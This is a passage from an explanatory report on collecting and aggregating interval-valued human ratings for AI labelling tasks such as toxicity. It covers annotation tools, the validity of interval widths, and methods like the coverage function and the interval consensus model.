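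The paper nevertheless describes Goldilocks as 20–48% more efficient. This figure compares it with collecting both single scores and all the pairwise comparisons. For toxicity, the two together take 238 + 502 = 740 seconds, and ranges take 20% less. For satiety, they take 821 seconds, and ranges take 48% less. The calculation is correct, but ranges save time only for a project that would otherwise collect both. Most projects collect only one kind of rating, and those that need comparisons can often manage with a sample of the pairs. For a project that now collects single scores, Goldilocks would take more time.

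Whether intervals are worth their extra cost depends on how much of the spread in single scores is due to ambiguity. By the condition in the previous section, intervals that cost 2.5 times as much as single scores yield a more precise average for the same money only if arbitrary choices within the raters' intervals cause at least 60% of the variance in single scores. At 1.4 times the cost, 28% is enough. A team that only wants average toxicity scores will therefore usually do better with more raters giving single scores, unless its comments are very ambiguous. The condition doesn't account for the other information in intervals, such as whether the raters' acceptable scores overlap.

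Other projects may take longer. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang paid workers $7 to rate ten comments with a similar tool, a median of $15.90 an hour. That implies about 26 minutes for the ten comments, compared with ten minutes in the earlier study, though some workers also had context or extra guidelines to read, and some may have taken breaks. With five ranges per comment, the workers' pay alone came to $3.50 per comment.

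Goldilocks also takes more work to set up, because someone has to select and place the seed examples. Chen and colleagues foresee further difficulties with large datasets:

- As more items join the scale, the anchors become so dense that a tiny movement of the handle passes several of them. The researchers suggest letting raters zoom in.
- A rare item may be more extreme than every seed example, which leaves no room for it at the end of the scale.
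- The anchors need updating between sessions. The researchers propose combining several raters' intervals into new anchors after each round, but they haven't tested how best to do this.

Anchors are also harder to use with long texts. The comments in the study had at most 280 characters, so workers could read an anchor quickly. Chen and colleagues expect that longer texts would need a different design, and that summaries of different articles can't sensibly be compared. Both problems probably arise when raters judge the helpfulness of chatbot answers, which may run to several paragraphs and respond to very different prompts. An answer to a medical question is a poor anchor for a poem, so each prompt might need its own set of examples.

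Projects that need only a ranking can use a plain slider, which takes less work than collecting two bounds. Han and colleagues compared sliders with a method in which raters repeatedly picked the best and worst of four items. The sliders gave similar results with much less work, and the researchers recommend them for large datasets.

### Available tools

Several survey and annotation tools now offer a slider with two handles. The one in Potato, an annotation tool, is called *Goldilocks Range / Dual-Thumb Slider*. It shares the Goldilocks name with the procedure of Chen and colleagues, but it has neither example anchors nor separate steps for the two bounds. It stores the lower and upper values separately and accepts zero-width intervals.

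One sample question in Potato's manual asks which formality scores would be acceptable for an email, and another asks for the range in which the rater believes the correct answer lies. The first collects acceptance intervals and the second uncertainty intervals, but the stored numbers look the same. By default, the slider's two handles start at the ends of the scale, and raters can continue without setting a range. The manual suggests starting both handles at the midpoint if raters tend not to move them. Untouched sliders then produce intervals of zero width, which are easier to spot, but starting at the midpoint may also encourage narrow intervals.

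SurveyJS's *Range Slider* lets users drag the whole range along the scale without changing its width. This is convenient for filtering prices in an online shop, but in a rating task it makes it easy to give every item the same width. Sawtooth Software's *Sliders*, a template for market research surveys, lets the designer set the starting values of both handles. Kloft and colleagues used SoSci Survey for their study of personality traits. They added instructions on what the position and width of the interval should express, and removed adjectives that would be hard to rate with an interval, such as "extraordinary".

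To collect comparisons with example anchors, a team could start from the code that Chen and Zhang published with *Judgment Sieve*. The code runs in a web browser and stores the answers through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

Written descriptions can also serve as anchors. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) studies behavioural tendencies in AI systems, apparently with a language model as the rater. The model read a description of the levels from −3 to 3 and marked the range of levels for which a given answer to a test question was correct. Its ranges tended to be longer than the designers' stored ranges where those were short and stopped at 0, and shorter where those were long. The stored ranges were also machine-generated, so the comparison doesn't show which were right.

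Any tool a team chooses should record where the handles started and whether the rater moved each one. Otherwise, a rater who meant to select the whole scale can leave the same interval as one who skipped the question.

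## Whether the width of an interval can be trusted

Even when a rater moves both handles deliberately, the width of her interval may have little to do with the item. If she marks 2–5 for a comment on the seven-point toxicity scale, the comment may be ambiguous, but she may also mark intervals three points wide for almost everything, or the slider's starting positions may have influenced her.

In psychology, *construct validity* is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, in this case ambiguity. One part of it is *discriminant validity*, which requires that measurements of different things not be interchangeable. If the people who gave wide intervals for toxicity always gave wide intervals for grammar too, the widths would probably describe the people and not the texts. *Test–retest reliability* is the extent to which people give similar answers when asked the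 same questions again later. A *response style* is a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question, such as always choosing the middle of the scale. Such a habit can be very stable, so widths can have high test–retest reliability without being valid.

### Do widths follow the question?

The most direct evidence comes from Ellerby and colleagues' validation study of the ellipse format. They designed some questions to draw wider answers than others.

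The first part tested only whether people could use the tool. A chart gave the natural lifespans of eight kinds of pet, such as 15 to 20 years for a cat, and respondents copied each range onto a scale. The average correlation between the ranges they drew and those on the chart was 0.89 for widths and 0.97 for midpoints.

In the second part, respondents saw sets of 35 blue and yellow marbles, arranged in five rows of seven. For each set, they drew one ellipse on a scale from 0 to 7 to estimate how many marbles in each row were blue. They first saw only one marble per row, then four, and finally all seven. In some sets, every row had the same number of blue marbles. In others the rows differed, so even someone who could see every marble had to answer with a range. The researchers could therefore vary how much respondents knew separately from how much the rows differed.

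The widths had an average correlation of 0.75 with the range of numbers that were still possible. Leaving out the terms for colour, none of which was significant, the statistical model of the widths was roughly

$$w\approx 0.78\,h+0.99\,d-0.89\,hd$$

where *w* is the width as a share of the scale, *h* the share of marbles that were hidden, and *d* the largest visible difference between rows, as a share of seven marbles. When nothing was hidden, a difference of three marbles between rows made the interval about three marbles wide, as it should. With six of the seven marbles hidden and no visible difference, the predicted width is 4.7 marbles, although the number of blue ones could still vary by 6.

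Ellerby and colleagues call this shortfall overconfidence, but nobody had told the respondents how sure to be. Their midpoints suggest that they thought each hidden marble was equally likely to be blue or yellow. If so, six hidden marbles would include between one and five blue ones 97% of the time, and this would hold for all five rows at once 85% of the time. An interval four marbles wide would therefore be sensible, and a width of 4.7 isn't obviously too narrow.

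The third part was closest to subjective labelling, because the researchers changed the wording or the picture and had no exact width to compare the answers with. Respondents gave wider intervals for the temperature in England when the question didn't name a month. They gave wider intervals when rating how well "I like reading books and watching television" described them than when rating either half of the sentence. Their intervals were also wider when they counted "cars" in a picture than when they counted "vehicles". When they counted blue marbles among solid-coloured ones, the average width was 1.9 points on a 100-point scale. It rose to 10.3 when the colours shaded from blue into green, and to 20.6 when some marbles were partly blue and partly yellow.

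Respondents also rated how well adjectives described them. Intervals were narrowest for common words such as "talkative", wider for rare ones such as "garrulous", and widest for invented ones such as "brendacious". Nobody circled the whole scale for a common word, but about half of the answers for rare words and most of those for invented words covered it.

Two results are less reassuring. One question asked about a recycling rate of 10% that increases by 50%, which could mean 15% or 60%. The intervals were on average three times as wide as for a rate that "doubles", but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.161), because most people adopted one of the two meanings without reporting the other. Only a minority marked the range from 15% to 60%. Width therefore reflects only the ambiguity that a rater notices. If half the raters take a comment as a joke, the other half take it as an insult,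 and neither half thinks of the alternative, all the intervals may be narrow. The ambiguity then shows up in the disagreement between raters but not in the average width.

The other problem is that some people marked only the centre point for the invented words, such as "brendacious", as they might have done on an ordinary scale. Their intervals made them look completely certain, although they presumably had no idea what the words meant.

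The study shows that average widths change with large, deliberate differences between questions, but not that one rater's width for one comment is accurate, which is a much harder test. Everyone also answered the questions in the same order, so practice may have affected the later answers.

### Do people like giving intervals?

Afterwards, the respondents in the validation study rated the format on a five-point scale of agreement. The averages were 4.18 for "easy to use", 4.35 for communicating the answer they wanted to give, 4.53 for liking it overall, and 2.05 for "unnecessarily complex". These scores are hard to interpret without another format to compare them with.

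In *Do People Prefer to Give Interval-Valued or Point Estimates and Why?* (Ellerby and Wagner, 2021), 80 people estimated the weight of a jar of sweets and the number of sweets of four colours in it. Half drew ellipses to give intervals, and the other half marked single points. Ellipses did better on all four satisfaction questions. Nobody tried both formats, so the study doesn't show which one a person would choose. The task also took only about five minutes, and a crowdworker who has to set two bounds for hundreds of comments may like intervals less.

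### The rater's share of the width

Some of the same experiments also show how much people differ in the widths they usually give. In Ellerby and Wagner, in *Does Permitting Uncertain Estimates Help or Hinder the Wisdom of Crowds?*, the researchers analysed the estimates from the jar experiment. Ellerby, Miles and colleagues, in *Insights from interval-valued ratings of consumer products*, had 40 people taste eight snacks and say, among other things, how likely they were to buy each one. In both studies and in the marble task, the researchers fitted models that separate a rater's usual width from the effect of the item. Squaring the standard deviations they report gives each source's share of the variance in width:

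| Task | Rater | Item | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue marbles per row | 39% | 3% | 57% |
| Jar of sweets | 57% | 9% | 34% |
| Likelihood of buying a snack | 74% | 1% | 25% |

These are shares of the variance left after the models accounted for other measured influences, such as the number of hidden marbles or the respondent's opinion of the snack's taste. The table therefore understates the effect of the items, especially for the marbles, which the researchers varied on purpose. The rater's share is still large, and is largest in the snack task, the only subjective one. People differed much more in how wide they made their intervals than in where they put them. For midpoints, the same calculation attributes 4% of the remaining variance to raters in the marble task and 19% in the snack task.

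Even when the rater accounts for a large share of the variation in width, the widths may reflect real uncertainty. Someone who rarely eats snacks may be unsure about all eight. But differences between raters still affect comparisons of items' average widths. In the marble task, raters' usual widths had a standard deviation of 16.5 points on a 100-point scale. If five different people rate each item, the choice of raters alone will give the average widths a standard deviation of about 7 points (16.5/√5) across items.

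This source of noise disappears from comparisons between items if the same people rate all of them. Otherwise, an analyst can subtract each rater's average width or use a model that estimates it, as Kloft and colleagues do in their interval consensus model. The original bounds should still be kept alongside the corrected ones. If an interval means the scores a rater accepts, a tolerant person's wide intervals may accurately reflect her standards, and shrinking them would misrepresent her.

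### Reliable widths, but of what?

Researchers at the University of Marburg have tested widths for reliability and discriminant validity. In their study of personality traits, Kloft and colleagues asked 224 people to rate how well various adjectives had described them over the previous year, and to do so again six to eight weeks later. Each person rated half of the adjectives with an ordinary slider and half with a two-handled one. These are the correlations between the first and second occasions:

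| Measure | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Interval locations | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Interval widths | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The researchers' model estimated each person's general level from many adjectives, so the correlations for individual answers would be lower. Within each occasion, locations and single scores agreed closely, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.96. The order of the formats made little difference, so people had probably not just placed two bounds around a number they remembered from the ordinary slider. A team that collects intervals can therefore expect to learn at least as much about location as it would from single scores. The jar experiment supports this. On a scale from 0 to 120, interval midpoints were off by 22.8 points on average and single estimates by 23.5, a difference that was not significant.

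Widths were also fairly stable, but it is less clear what they measured. People's widths for extraversion and conscientiousness correlated at 0.94 on the first occasion and 0.96 on the second, compared with about 0.3 for the locations. Correlations this high suggest that the two widths measure almost the same thing, even if people whose sociability varies from day to day also tend to vary in their tidiness.

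Widths for the two traits on the same day were also more alike than widths for the same trait several weeks apart. People may have settled on a comfortable width for each session, and Kloft and colleagues consider such a response style the most plausible explanation. In a further analysis, they found some signs that widths for each trait also contained something specific to that trait, but the estimate for conscientiousness was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

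If each rater had a favourite width, they should use it in other tasks too. Kloft and Heck collected intervals for 92 items in seven tasks, which included self-ratings, estimates and judgements about the meaning of words such as "often". They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying influences that would explain which answers rise and fall together. A habit that held across tasks would appear as one strong factor behind all 92 widths, but they found no such factor. Instead, the widths grouped closely by task, and similar tasks had more in common.

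So people adjust their widths to the type of task. But tasks of the same type shared influences on width, and these could be habits specific to that type. For example, someone might always mark wide intervals when describing herself and narrow ones when making forecasts. This possibility matters for AI training data because a labelling project typically asks the same type of question thousands of times. A habit that affects only toxicity ratings would distort a toxicity dataset as much as one that affects every kind of rating.

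### Intervals that are too narrow

Questions of fact allow a stricter test, the *hit rate*, or the share of intervals that contain the right answer. If people are 80% sure of their intervals, the hit rate should be 80%, but in experiments it is usually much lower.

*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes a comparison by Soll and Klayman (2004) that is part of the evidence that people are more overconfident when they give an interval all at once. Some people gave a single interval that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Others gave the two bounds separately, naming one number they were 90% sure the answer was above and another they were 90% sure it was below. Both methods leave a 10% chance of error on each side if people split their doubt evenly, so well-calibrated people would give the same bounds either way. Soll and Klayman found that some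 intervals were only 40% as wide as they should have been. If errors follow a normal distribution, an 80% interval shortened that much contains the right answer only 39% of the time.

Part of the problem may be that people don't take the percentage literally. In another experiment, people gave ten intervals with 90% confidence and then estimated how many were correct. Their average estimate was six, although 90% confidence implies nine. A rating form that asks for bounds with "90% confidence" may therefore collect intervals that raters trust much less than that.

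People may also give narrow intervals because they want to be informative. Yaniv and Foster (1995) described a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In their model, the person who receives an estimate judges it by a score such as

$$L=\frac{|t-m|}{g}+\alpha\ln g$$

where *t* is the true value, *m* the midpoint, *g* the width and *α* the importance of being precise. Lower scores are better. Suppose a person in a photo was 38. One rater answers 33–37 and another 10–70. With *α* = 1, the narrow interval scores 0.75 + 1.39 = 2.14 and the wide one 0.03 + 4.09 = 4.13. The narrow interval wins although it misses the true age, because an interval of 60 years is almost useless.

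People may reward narrow intervals. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite studies in which people preferred advisers who gave more precise estimates, and even preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when they couldn't easily check who was right. Clients who hire crowdworkers to label toxicity also have no true score to check the ratings against. A worker may give narrow intervals to look competent, while one who fears having work rejected may give wide ones to be safe.

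In the jar experiment, Ellerby and Wagner found that people with narrow intervals were no more accurate than people with wide ones. They suspected that participants had made little effort because the sweets were awarded by random draw, or that the task was too hard because many sweets were hidden. In a second experiment, 22 people counted penguins in photographs. This time the prize went to the person whose intervals contained the most correct answers, and narrower intervals broke ties.

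After changing both the task and the prize, the researchers found that narrower intervals did go with smaller errors, but they couldn't tell which change had made the difference. In the model, each extra point of width went with about half a point of extra error for estimates near 50 penguins, but there was hardly any relationship for estimates near 150. For labelling projects, this means that widths from unmotivated raters may contain little information, even when they look plausible.

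A commenter on *The case for overconfidence is overstated* notes that paying people only for accuracy encourages them to widen their intervals, and that it isn't obvious how much to reward narrowness. A fixed confidence level solves this problem. Suppose a rater loses one cent for each point of width and *k* cents for each point by which the true value lies outside the interval. Raising the upper bound slightly pays off as long as the chance that the true value lies above it exceeds 1/*k*. With *k* = 10, the rater does best by leaving a 10% chance on each side, which gives an honest 80% interval. This method only works when there is a true value.

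### What can replace a hit rate

A hit rate can only be calculated against a true value, and there is none when raters report the toxicity scores they accept. The raters' average score is a poor substitute. Suppose five raters answer 1–2, 1–2, 3–5, 6–7 and 6–7, and the average is 4. The hit rate would be 20%, although all five may have described their own standards accurately. If they had answered 1–5, 1–5, 2–6, 3–7 and 3–7, the hit rate would be 100%. This measures agreement between raters, so using it for quality control would penalise people with minority views.

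Kloft and colleagues had the same difficulty with personality, where they could not easily define the right width for an answer. They suggest focusing on whether the widths are in the right order, with people who vary more giving wider intervals. The equivalent for a labelling project is whether more ambiguous items get wider intervals.

A project can also check an interval against the rater's own later judgement instead of the crowd's average. After a week, it could show her the same comment and ask for a single score, which should lie within her earlier interval. Or it could test the bounds directly by asking, if she marked 3–5, whether she would accept a 5 and reject a 6. Someone who marks the whole scale always passes the single-score test, so the project also needs to ask about values outside the interval or check the intervals on items that should get narrow ones.

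Such control items are easiest to build when the task has a known range, like the pets' lifespans. For toxicity, a team could include comments that the guidelines place at exactly one score, which should get an interval of zero width. It could also include a few texts that give no basis for a judgement, such as strings of invented words. These should get the whole scale, if the instructions tell raters to mark all of it when they can't judge. Someone who marks the centre point for an invented text has probably misunderstood the format. But passing these tests doesn't guarantee accurate widths on other items. In the validation study, the typical error in width was about 6 points out of 100 when people copied a range from a chart and about 31 points when they had to judge the marbles themselves.

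Repeat ratings can separate a rater's habits from her view of an item. The analyst subtracts the rater's average interval width in each session, then checks whether the items that got wider intervals than usual in the first session also did in the second. The correlations of 0.73 and 0.81 in the Marburg study show whether the same people gave wide intervals, but not whether they gave them for the same items.

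The number of raters also matters. If *σ*_I, *σ*_R and *σ*_E are the standard deviations due to items, raters' habits and everything else, the reliability of an item's average width over *n* raters is

$$\rho_W=\frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2+(\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2)/n}$$

when different people rate each item. When the same people rate all items, *σ*_R drops out. Using the marble task's values of 16.5 for habits and 19.9 for the remainder, and assuming that true differences between items have a standard deviation of 10, five raters per item give a reliability of 0.43. It rises to 0.56 if the same five people rate everything. With 15 raters per item, the values are 0.69 and 0.79. A project with five raters per item should therefore be cautious about calling any single comment ambiguous because its average width is high.

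Another check is to add context, which should narrow the intervals if an item was unclear because context was missing. In Chen and Zhang's experiment, the most ambiguous items did get narrower ranges when raters saw the context. But a wider interval after new information is not necessarily a failure. In some of the marble sets, average widths grew as more marbles became visible, because respondents discovered that the rows differed more than they had expected.

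A team can test whether the form affects interval widths by randomly assigning raters to different starting positions. *Slider versus Likert scales* mentions an experiment with single scores in which people chose the midpoint less often on a slider than on a conventional scale. The researcher attributed this to the slider starting at the midpoint. Perhaps people felt they had to move it. A two-handled slider with both handles at the midpoint might likewise discourage zero-width answers, even from raters who are certain that a comment belongs in the middle. The team could also ask some raters which scores would be wrong instead of which would be right, an approach Kloft and colleagues suggest for getting more valid intervals. If the two questions produce very different widths for the same comments, the team should interview a few raters about how they chose their bounds before collecting thousands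 more.

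## Combining intervals from several raters

Anyone who needs a single training target or verdict per item has to combine the raters' intervals, and some methods erase the disagreement the intervals recorded. Suppose five raters judge the toxicity of a comment on a scale from 0 to 1 and mark [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.3], [0.1, 0.2], [0.7, 0.9] and [0.8, 0.9]. Three find the comment mild, two find it severe, and none accepts a value between 0.3 and 0.7.

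| Rule | Combined result | Raters who accept its midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the lower bounds, mean of the upper bounds | [0.38, 0.52] | 0 of 5 |
| Median of the lower bounds, median of the upper bounds | [0.2, 0.3] | 2 of 5 |
| Intersection (values inside every interval) | empty | – |
| Hull (lowest lower bound to highest upper bound) | [0.1, 0.9] | 0 of 5 |
| Coverage function (share of raters who accept each value) | 40% from 0.1 to 0.3, 0% from 0.3 to 0.7, 20% from 0.7 to 0.8, 40% from 0.8 to 0.9 | – |

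The mean bounds describe a moderately toxic comment, but no rater considered it moderately toxic. The median bounds give the majority's view, and they would be the same if the two dissenters had marked [0.4, 0.5]. The median is also unstable when the camps are nearly equal in size. If one of the three mild raters had marked [0.7, 0.9] instead, the median bounds would change to [0.7, 0.9]. If the rater who marked [0.1, 0.2] had dropped out, they would be [0.45, 0.6], a range no rater accepts.

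The hull, [0.1, 0.9], includes every rater's interval, but half of its width is the gap between the two groups. Five undecided raters who all marked [0.1, 0.9] would produce the same hull, so this rule makes disagreement look like ambiguity. Only the coverage function shows both groups and the gap between them.

### Which reading supports which rule

Averaging the bounds makes sense if all the raters are estimating the same quantity and their errors go in different directions. When five people estimate the age of a person in a photo, some guess too high and others too low, and the mean cancels part of the error. The median does much the same and gives outliers from careless raters less influence. Averaging acceptance intervals doesn't have this benefit, because the differences between them aren't errors.

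The intersection is useful under both readings. If every interval is certain to contain the right value, that value must lie in the intersection. If each interval gives the values a rater accepts, the intersection contains the values that all raters accept. For the five raters, it is empty.

The hull suits an analyst who believes that at least one rater's interval contains the right value but doesn't know whose. Even then, [0.1, 0.3] together with [0.7, 0.9] would be more exact than the hull [0.1, 0.9]. The coverage function works best when the intervals show which scores each rater would accept. A height of 40% at 0.25 then means that two of the five raters would accept 0.25. If the intervals show uncertainty instead, the same height only means that two raters consider 0.25 possible, not that it has a 40% probability of being right.

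Forecasters face the same choice. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) advise teams that combine epidemic forecasts to start from a hypothesis about why the forecasts differ. Suppose one model predicts 100 cases with a standard deviation of 10 and another predicts 120 with a standard deviation of 5, both as normal distributions. If the differences between models are noise, the team can average the predicted values at each probability level, which gives a normal distribution with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. If each model describes a possible future, the team should average the probabilities instead, which gives a distribution with two peaks, the same mean and a standard deviation of 12.7.

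Averaging the bounds of uncertainty intervals with the same confidence level is an instance of the first method. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, a guide for forecasters, warns that the result can be too narrow when the intervals don't overlap, and suggests a mixture of probability distributions instead. For the five raters, a simple mixture would spread a fifth of the probability evenly over each person's interval. This would put 60% of the probability between 0.1 and 0.3 and 40% between 0.7 and 0.9.

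The mixture and the coverage function both keep the two camps apart, but they weight wide intervals differently. In the mixture, every rater has the same total probability, so a wider interval gives less to each value. This is right when intervals express uncertainty, because only one value can be correct. In the coverage function, a wide interval is as high as a narrow one, which is right when intervals express acceptance, because a rater who accepts ten values accepts each of them fully.

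Some rules give narrow intervals more weight on purpose. In an analysis of 15 experiments, Lyon and colleagues tested a method that multiplies each interval's midpoint by one minus its width before averaging. This can improve an estimate if narrow intervals come from people who know more. Applied to acceptance intervals, it would give raters more influence merely because they accept fewer scores.

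### What forecasters have learned about averaging

When questions have a right answer, researchers can compare the rules by how often the combined intervals contain it. Park and Budescu (2015) did this with existing data in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*. In one dataset, 95 bank traders and students gave 90% intervals, but their individual intervals contained the right answer only 33% of the time for general knowledge and 22% for economics and finance.

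Taking the mean or median of the bounds helped somewhat, but even large groups stayed far below 90%. The mean interval is exactly as wide as the average individual interval, so if people give intervals that are too narrow, averaging can correct their location but not their width. The hull reached almost 100% in large groups, but was so wide that it was hardly informative.

Park and Budescu proposed a compromise that runs from the lower quartile of the lower bounds to the upper quartile of the upper bounds. They tested it on a second dataset, in which 25 students had given 80% intervals. With groups of eight, the quartile rule's intervals contained the right answer 81.5% of the time, while those from mean and median bounds never exceeded 65%. But the median did best in a third dataset, in which 63 business students had forecast stock prices. These students were only slightly overconfident,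 with 90% intervals that were right 82% of the time, so the quartile rule made the combined intervals too wide.

*Combining Interval Forecasts* (2017), by Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, reaches a similar conclusion using a theoretical model and forecasts by professionals. The best rule in the study depends on how overconfident the forecasters are and how strongly their forecasts depend on one another. Dependence matters because combining forecasts doesn't cancel out mistakes that all the forecasters share.

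These results are useful for tasks like estimating age, but they can't settle how to combine toxicity ratings. For the five raters, the quartile rule gives [0.1, 0.9], the same as the hull, and there is no true score to show whether this is too wide. The rule was meant to correct overconfidence, and the two camps may not be overconfident.

### The coverage function

Wagner, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *From Interval-Valued Data to General Type-2 Fuzzy Sets*, developed the interval agreement approach to combine intervals with as little loss of information as possible. It represents the answers as a fuzzy set, a set to which a value can belong to any degree between 0 and 1. If *n* raters each give one interval, from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ, the degree to which a value *x* belongs is the coverage function:

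$$c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,l_i\le x\le u_i\,]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the interval contains *x* and 0 if it doesn't. One can also build the function in layers, as Wagner and colleagues do. In their example, four cybersecurity experts judged how hard it would be to attack a network component, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very hard). They answered [0.20, 0.50], [0.40, 0.80], [0.20, 0.60] and [0.19, 0.64]:

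- At least one interval contains each value from 0.19 to 0.80, which therefore has a degree of at least 0.25.
- At least two contain each value from 0.20 to 0.64 (0.5).
- At least three contain each value from 0.20 to 0.60 (0.75).
- All four contain each value from 0.40 to 0.50 (1).

Here the layers narrow towards a single peak, but for the five toxicity raters they split into two parts. The method allows the result to have more than one peak.

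Earlier methods for turning intervals into fuzzy sets first deleted outliers, including any interval that overlapped with no other. They then fitted the rest to a preset shape, such as a triangle. Wagner and colleagues object that analysts often can't tell whether an outlier is a mistake or a valid insight. They give every rater equal weight, so an unusual answer stays in the fuzzy set with a low degree of membership. A team can still remove answers it knows to be bad.

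In a survey about Nottingham's pubs, 18 residents marked intervals on a scale to show where "neutral" and "positive" ambience lie. For "neutral", one person marked 10–26 and another 77–100. For "positive", one marked 34–69, far below most others. Removing such answers moved the centre of mass of "positive" from 76.3 to 81.7. The centre of "neutral" moved only from 52.1 to 51.4, because its outliers lay on opposite sides. The centre alone would not have shown that two people had very unusual ideas of what "neutral" means.

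The approach can also separate disagreement between raters from changes in one rater's answers. When people answer the same question several times, the approach first builds a coverage function for each person and then combines these functions on a second dimension. One participant in a restaurant survey rated the food [0.62, 0.70] and, about eight weeks later, [0.31, 0.91]. In his coverage function, values in both intervals have a degree of 1, and values in only the wider one have a degree of 0.5.

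The coverage function rises where an interval begins and falls where one ends, so an analyst who knows it exactly can recover every lower and upper bound, and from these the results of all the other rules in the table. The area under it is the average width, which is 0.14 for the five raters. It doesn't record which lower bound belongs with which upper bound. For example, the intervals [0.2, 0.5] and [0.4, 0.7] have the same coverage function as [0.2, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.5], even though each rater in the first pair accepts values that the other rejects, while one rater in the second pair accepts everything the other does.

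The function's height also doesn't show how many raters are in each camp. Three raters find the comment mild and two find it severe, but the function reaches 40% on both sides of the gap. It rises to 60% only at 0.2, the single value that all three mild raters' intervals share. The heights are also imprecise when there are few raters. If these five are a random sample of a larger population, a share of 40% has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 7 for a sample of 50.

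Reducing the function to a single number can undo its benefits. For example, the centre of mass for the five raters is 0.46, in the middle of the gap. The centre of mass also gives wide intervals more influence than narrow ones, because they contribute more area.

### The interval consensus model

The coverage function gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. Kloft and colleagues designed the interval consensus model to give unreliable raters less. It belongs to cultural consensus theory, a family of methods from the 1980s for finding out what a group believes when there is no answer key. These methods infer each person's expertise from how well their answers to many questions fit the answers of the others. The interval model works in five steps:

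1. *Divide the scale into three parts.* On a scale from 0 to 1, the parts are the stretch below the interval, the interval itself and the stretch above it. For [0.1, 0.3], they are *p*₁ = 0.1, *p*₂ = 0.2 and *p*₃ = 0.7. The next step uses logarithms, which are undefined for zero. If some parts are zero, the researchers add 0.01 to every part in the dataset and rescale each interval's parts so that they add up to 1 again.

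2. *Turn the parts into a location and a width.* The transform compares the parts with each other:

$$Z^{\text{loc}}=\sqrt{\tfrac12}\,\log\frac{p_1}{p_3}\qquad\qquad Z^{\text{wid}}=\sqrt{\tfrac23}\,\log\frac{p_2}{\sqrt{p_1p_3}}$$

A location of zero means the interval lies in the middle of the scale. The transformed location and width can take any value, so the ends of the scale no longer limit them. The interval [0.8, 0.9] has a transformed width of −0.85, while [0.4, 0.5] has −1.23. An interval of the same length therefore counts as wider near the end of the scale, where it has less room.

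3. *Assume one consensus interval per item.* Item *j* has a consensus location and a consensus width, and each rater perceives them with some random error. For rater *i*, this error has a standard deviation of 1/(*E*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ). *E* is the rater's proficiency and *λ* the item's discernibility, meaning how easily raters can recognize the consensus for that item. Location and width each have their own *E* and *λ*.

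4. *Allow for the rater's habits.* A shifting bias, *b*, adds the same amount to all of a rater's locations, and another one does so for the widths. A scaling bias, *a*, pushes the rater's locations away from the middle of the scale if it is above 1 and towards the middle if it is below 1. With *T*ⱼ as the consensus location and *ε* as the error, the rater's answer has the location

$$Z^{\text{loc}}_{ij}=a_i\,(T_j+\varepsilon_{ij})+b_i$$

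 The formula for the width is the same without *a*.

5. *Estimate everything together.* A Bayesian procedure combines the data with mild prior assumptions, for example that a consensus interval rarely covers the whole scale. The researchers then convert the consensus location and width back into two bounds on the original scale.

The shifting bias for width accounts for raters who habitually set the handles far apart. Once the biases are removed, a rater's weight in the consensus is proportional to the square of their proficiency, *E*², so a rater with a proficiency of 2 has 16 times the weight of one with 0.5.

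Kloft and colleagues tested the model in a simulation with 10, 50, 100 or 200 raters and 5, 10, 20 or 40 items. They ran each of the 16 combinations 500 times and compared the model's consensus intervals with means and medians of the transformed answers. The model had a lower error in every combination. Going from 10 to 50 raters roughly halved its error, while more items helped only a little. Even with 10 raters and 5 items, the estimated consensus locations correlated at 0.92 with the true ones.

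However, the researchers generated all the data from the model itself. Every simulated item had exactly one consensus, and the simulated raters differed only in the ways the model corrects for, so the researchers expected the model to perform best. The simulation shows that the procedure can recover the consensus when its assumptions hold, and that the added complexity is then worthwhile. The researchers did not simulate panels containing two groups with different standards.

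The model also did well on real answers. In Kloft and Heck's study, 209 people, mainly psychology students, marked the range of probabilities that each of 16 expressions, such as "seldom" and "often", stands for. Three of the expressions have a clear right answer. The model placed "never" and "always" close to the ends of the scale and "fifty-fifty chance" in a narrow interval around 50%. The medians were similar for "fifty-fifty chance" but too far towards the middle for "never" and "always", because some people had given wide or misplaced intervals.

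*Interval Consensus Model*, a guide to the researchers' software, shows results for other expressions from a sample of 30 of these people. The consensus interval is 63–85% for "often", 6–21% for "rarely" and 38–68% for "potentially". The software also estimates the uncertainty of each bound. Given the model, the lower bound has a 95% probability of lying between 58% and 68% for "often" and between 28% and 48% for "potentially". The group therefore seems to give "potentially" a wider meaning than "often", and the estimate of that meaning is also less certain.

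### What happens to a consistent minority

Most of the people with the lowest estimated proficiency did not centre their interval for "fifty-fifty chance" on 50%. This supports interpreting proficiency as care or understanding, although the model also used these answers to estimate proficiency. Kloft and colleagues see it as an advantage that the model automatically gives such people less weight, since nobody has to choose an arbitrary rule for excluding them.

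For toxicity, the same calculation can penalize raters for having different standards. Suppose three raters find swearing toxic and sneers at religion mild, and two think the reverse. All five apply their standards consistently. On the transformed scale, the majority puts every swearing comment at 1 and every sneer at −1, and the minority does the opposite.

In a simplified version of the model, without biases or prior assumptions, equal weights give a consensus of 0.2 for swearing. The majority's answers are 0.8 away from it and the minority's are 1.2 away. If each rater's weight is then set to one divided by the squared distance, the consensus moves to 0.54. It is now closer to the majority and further from the minority, so the weights become still more unequal. The next two rounds give 0.89 and 0.995, which is almost exactly the majority's view, and the two minority raters seem to have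 very low proficiency. In real data, the majority's own inconsistencies and the model's prior assumptions would stop the weights from becoming so extreme, but they would still move in the same direction.

The outcome is different for a minority that is stricter about everything. If two raters place every comment higher than the other three by the same amount, the model can attribute the entire difference to shifting bias. All five can then have high proficiency, but the model treats the stricter standard as a bias to correct. Because it assumes that these biases average zero, the consensus tends to lie between the two groups, where perhaps nobody would put it.

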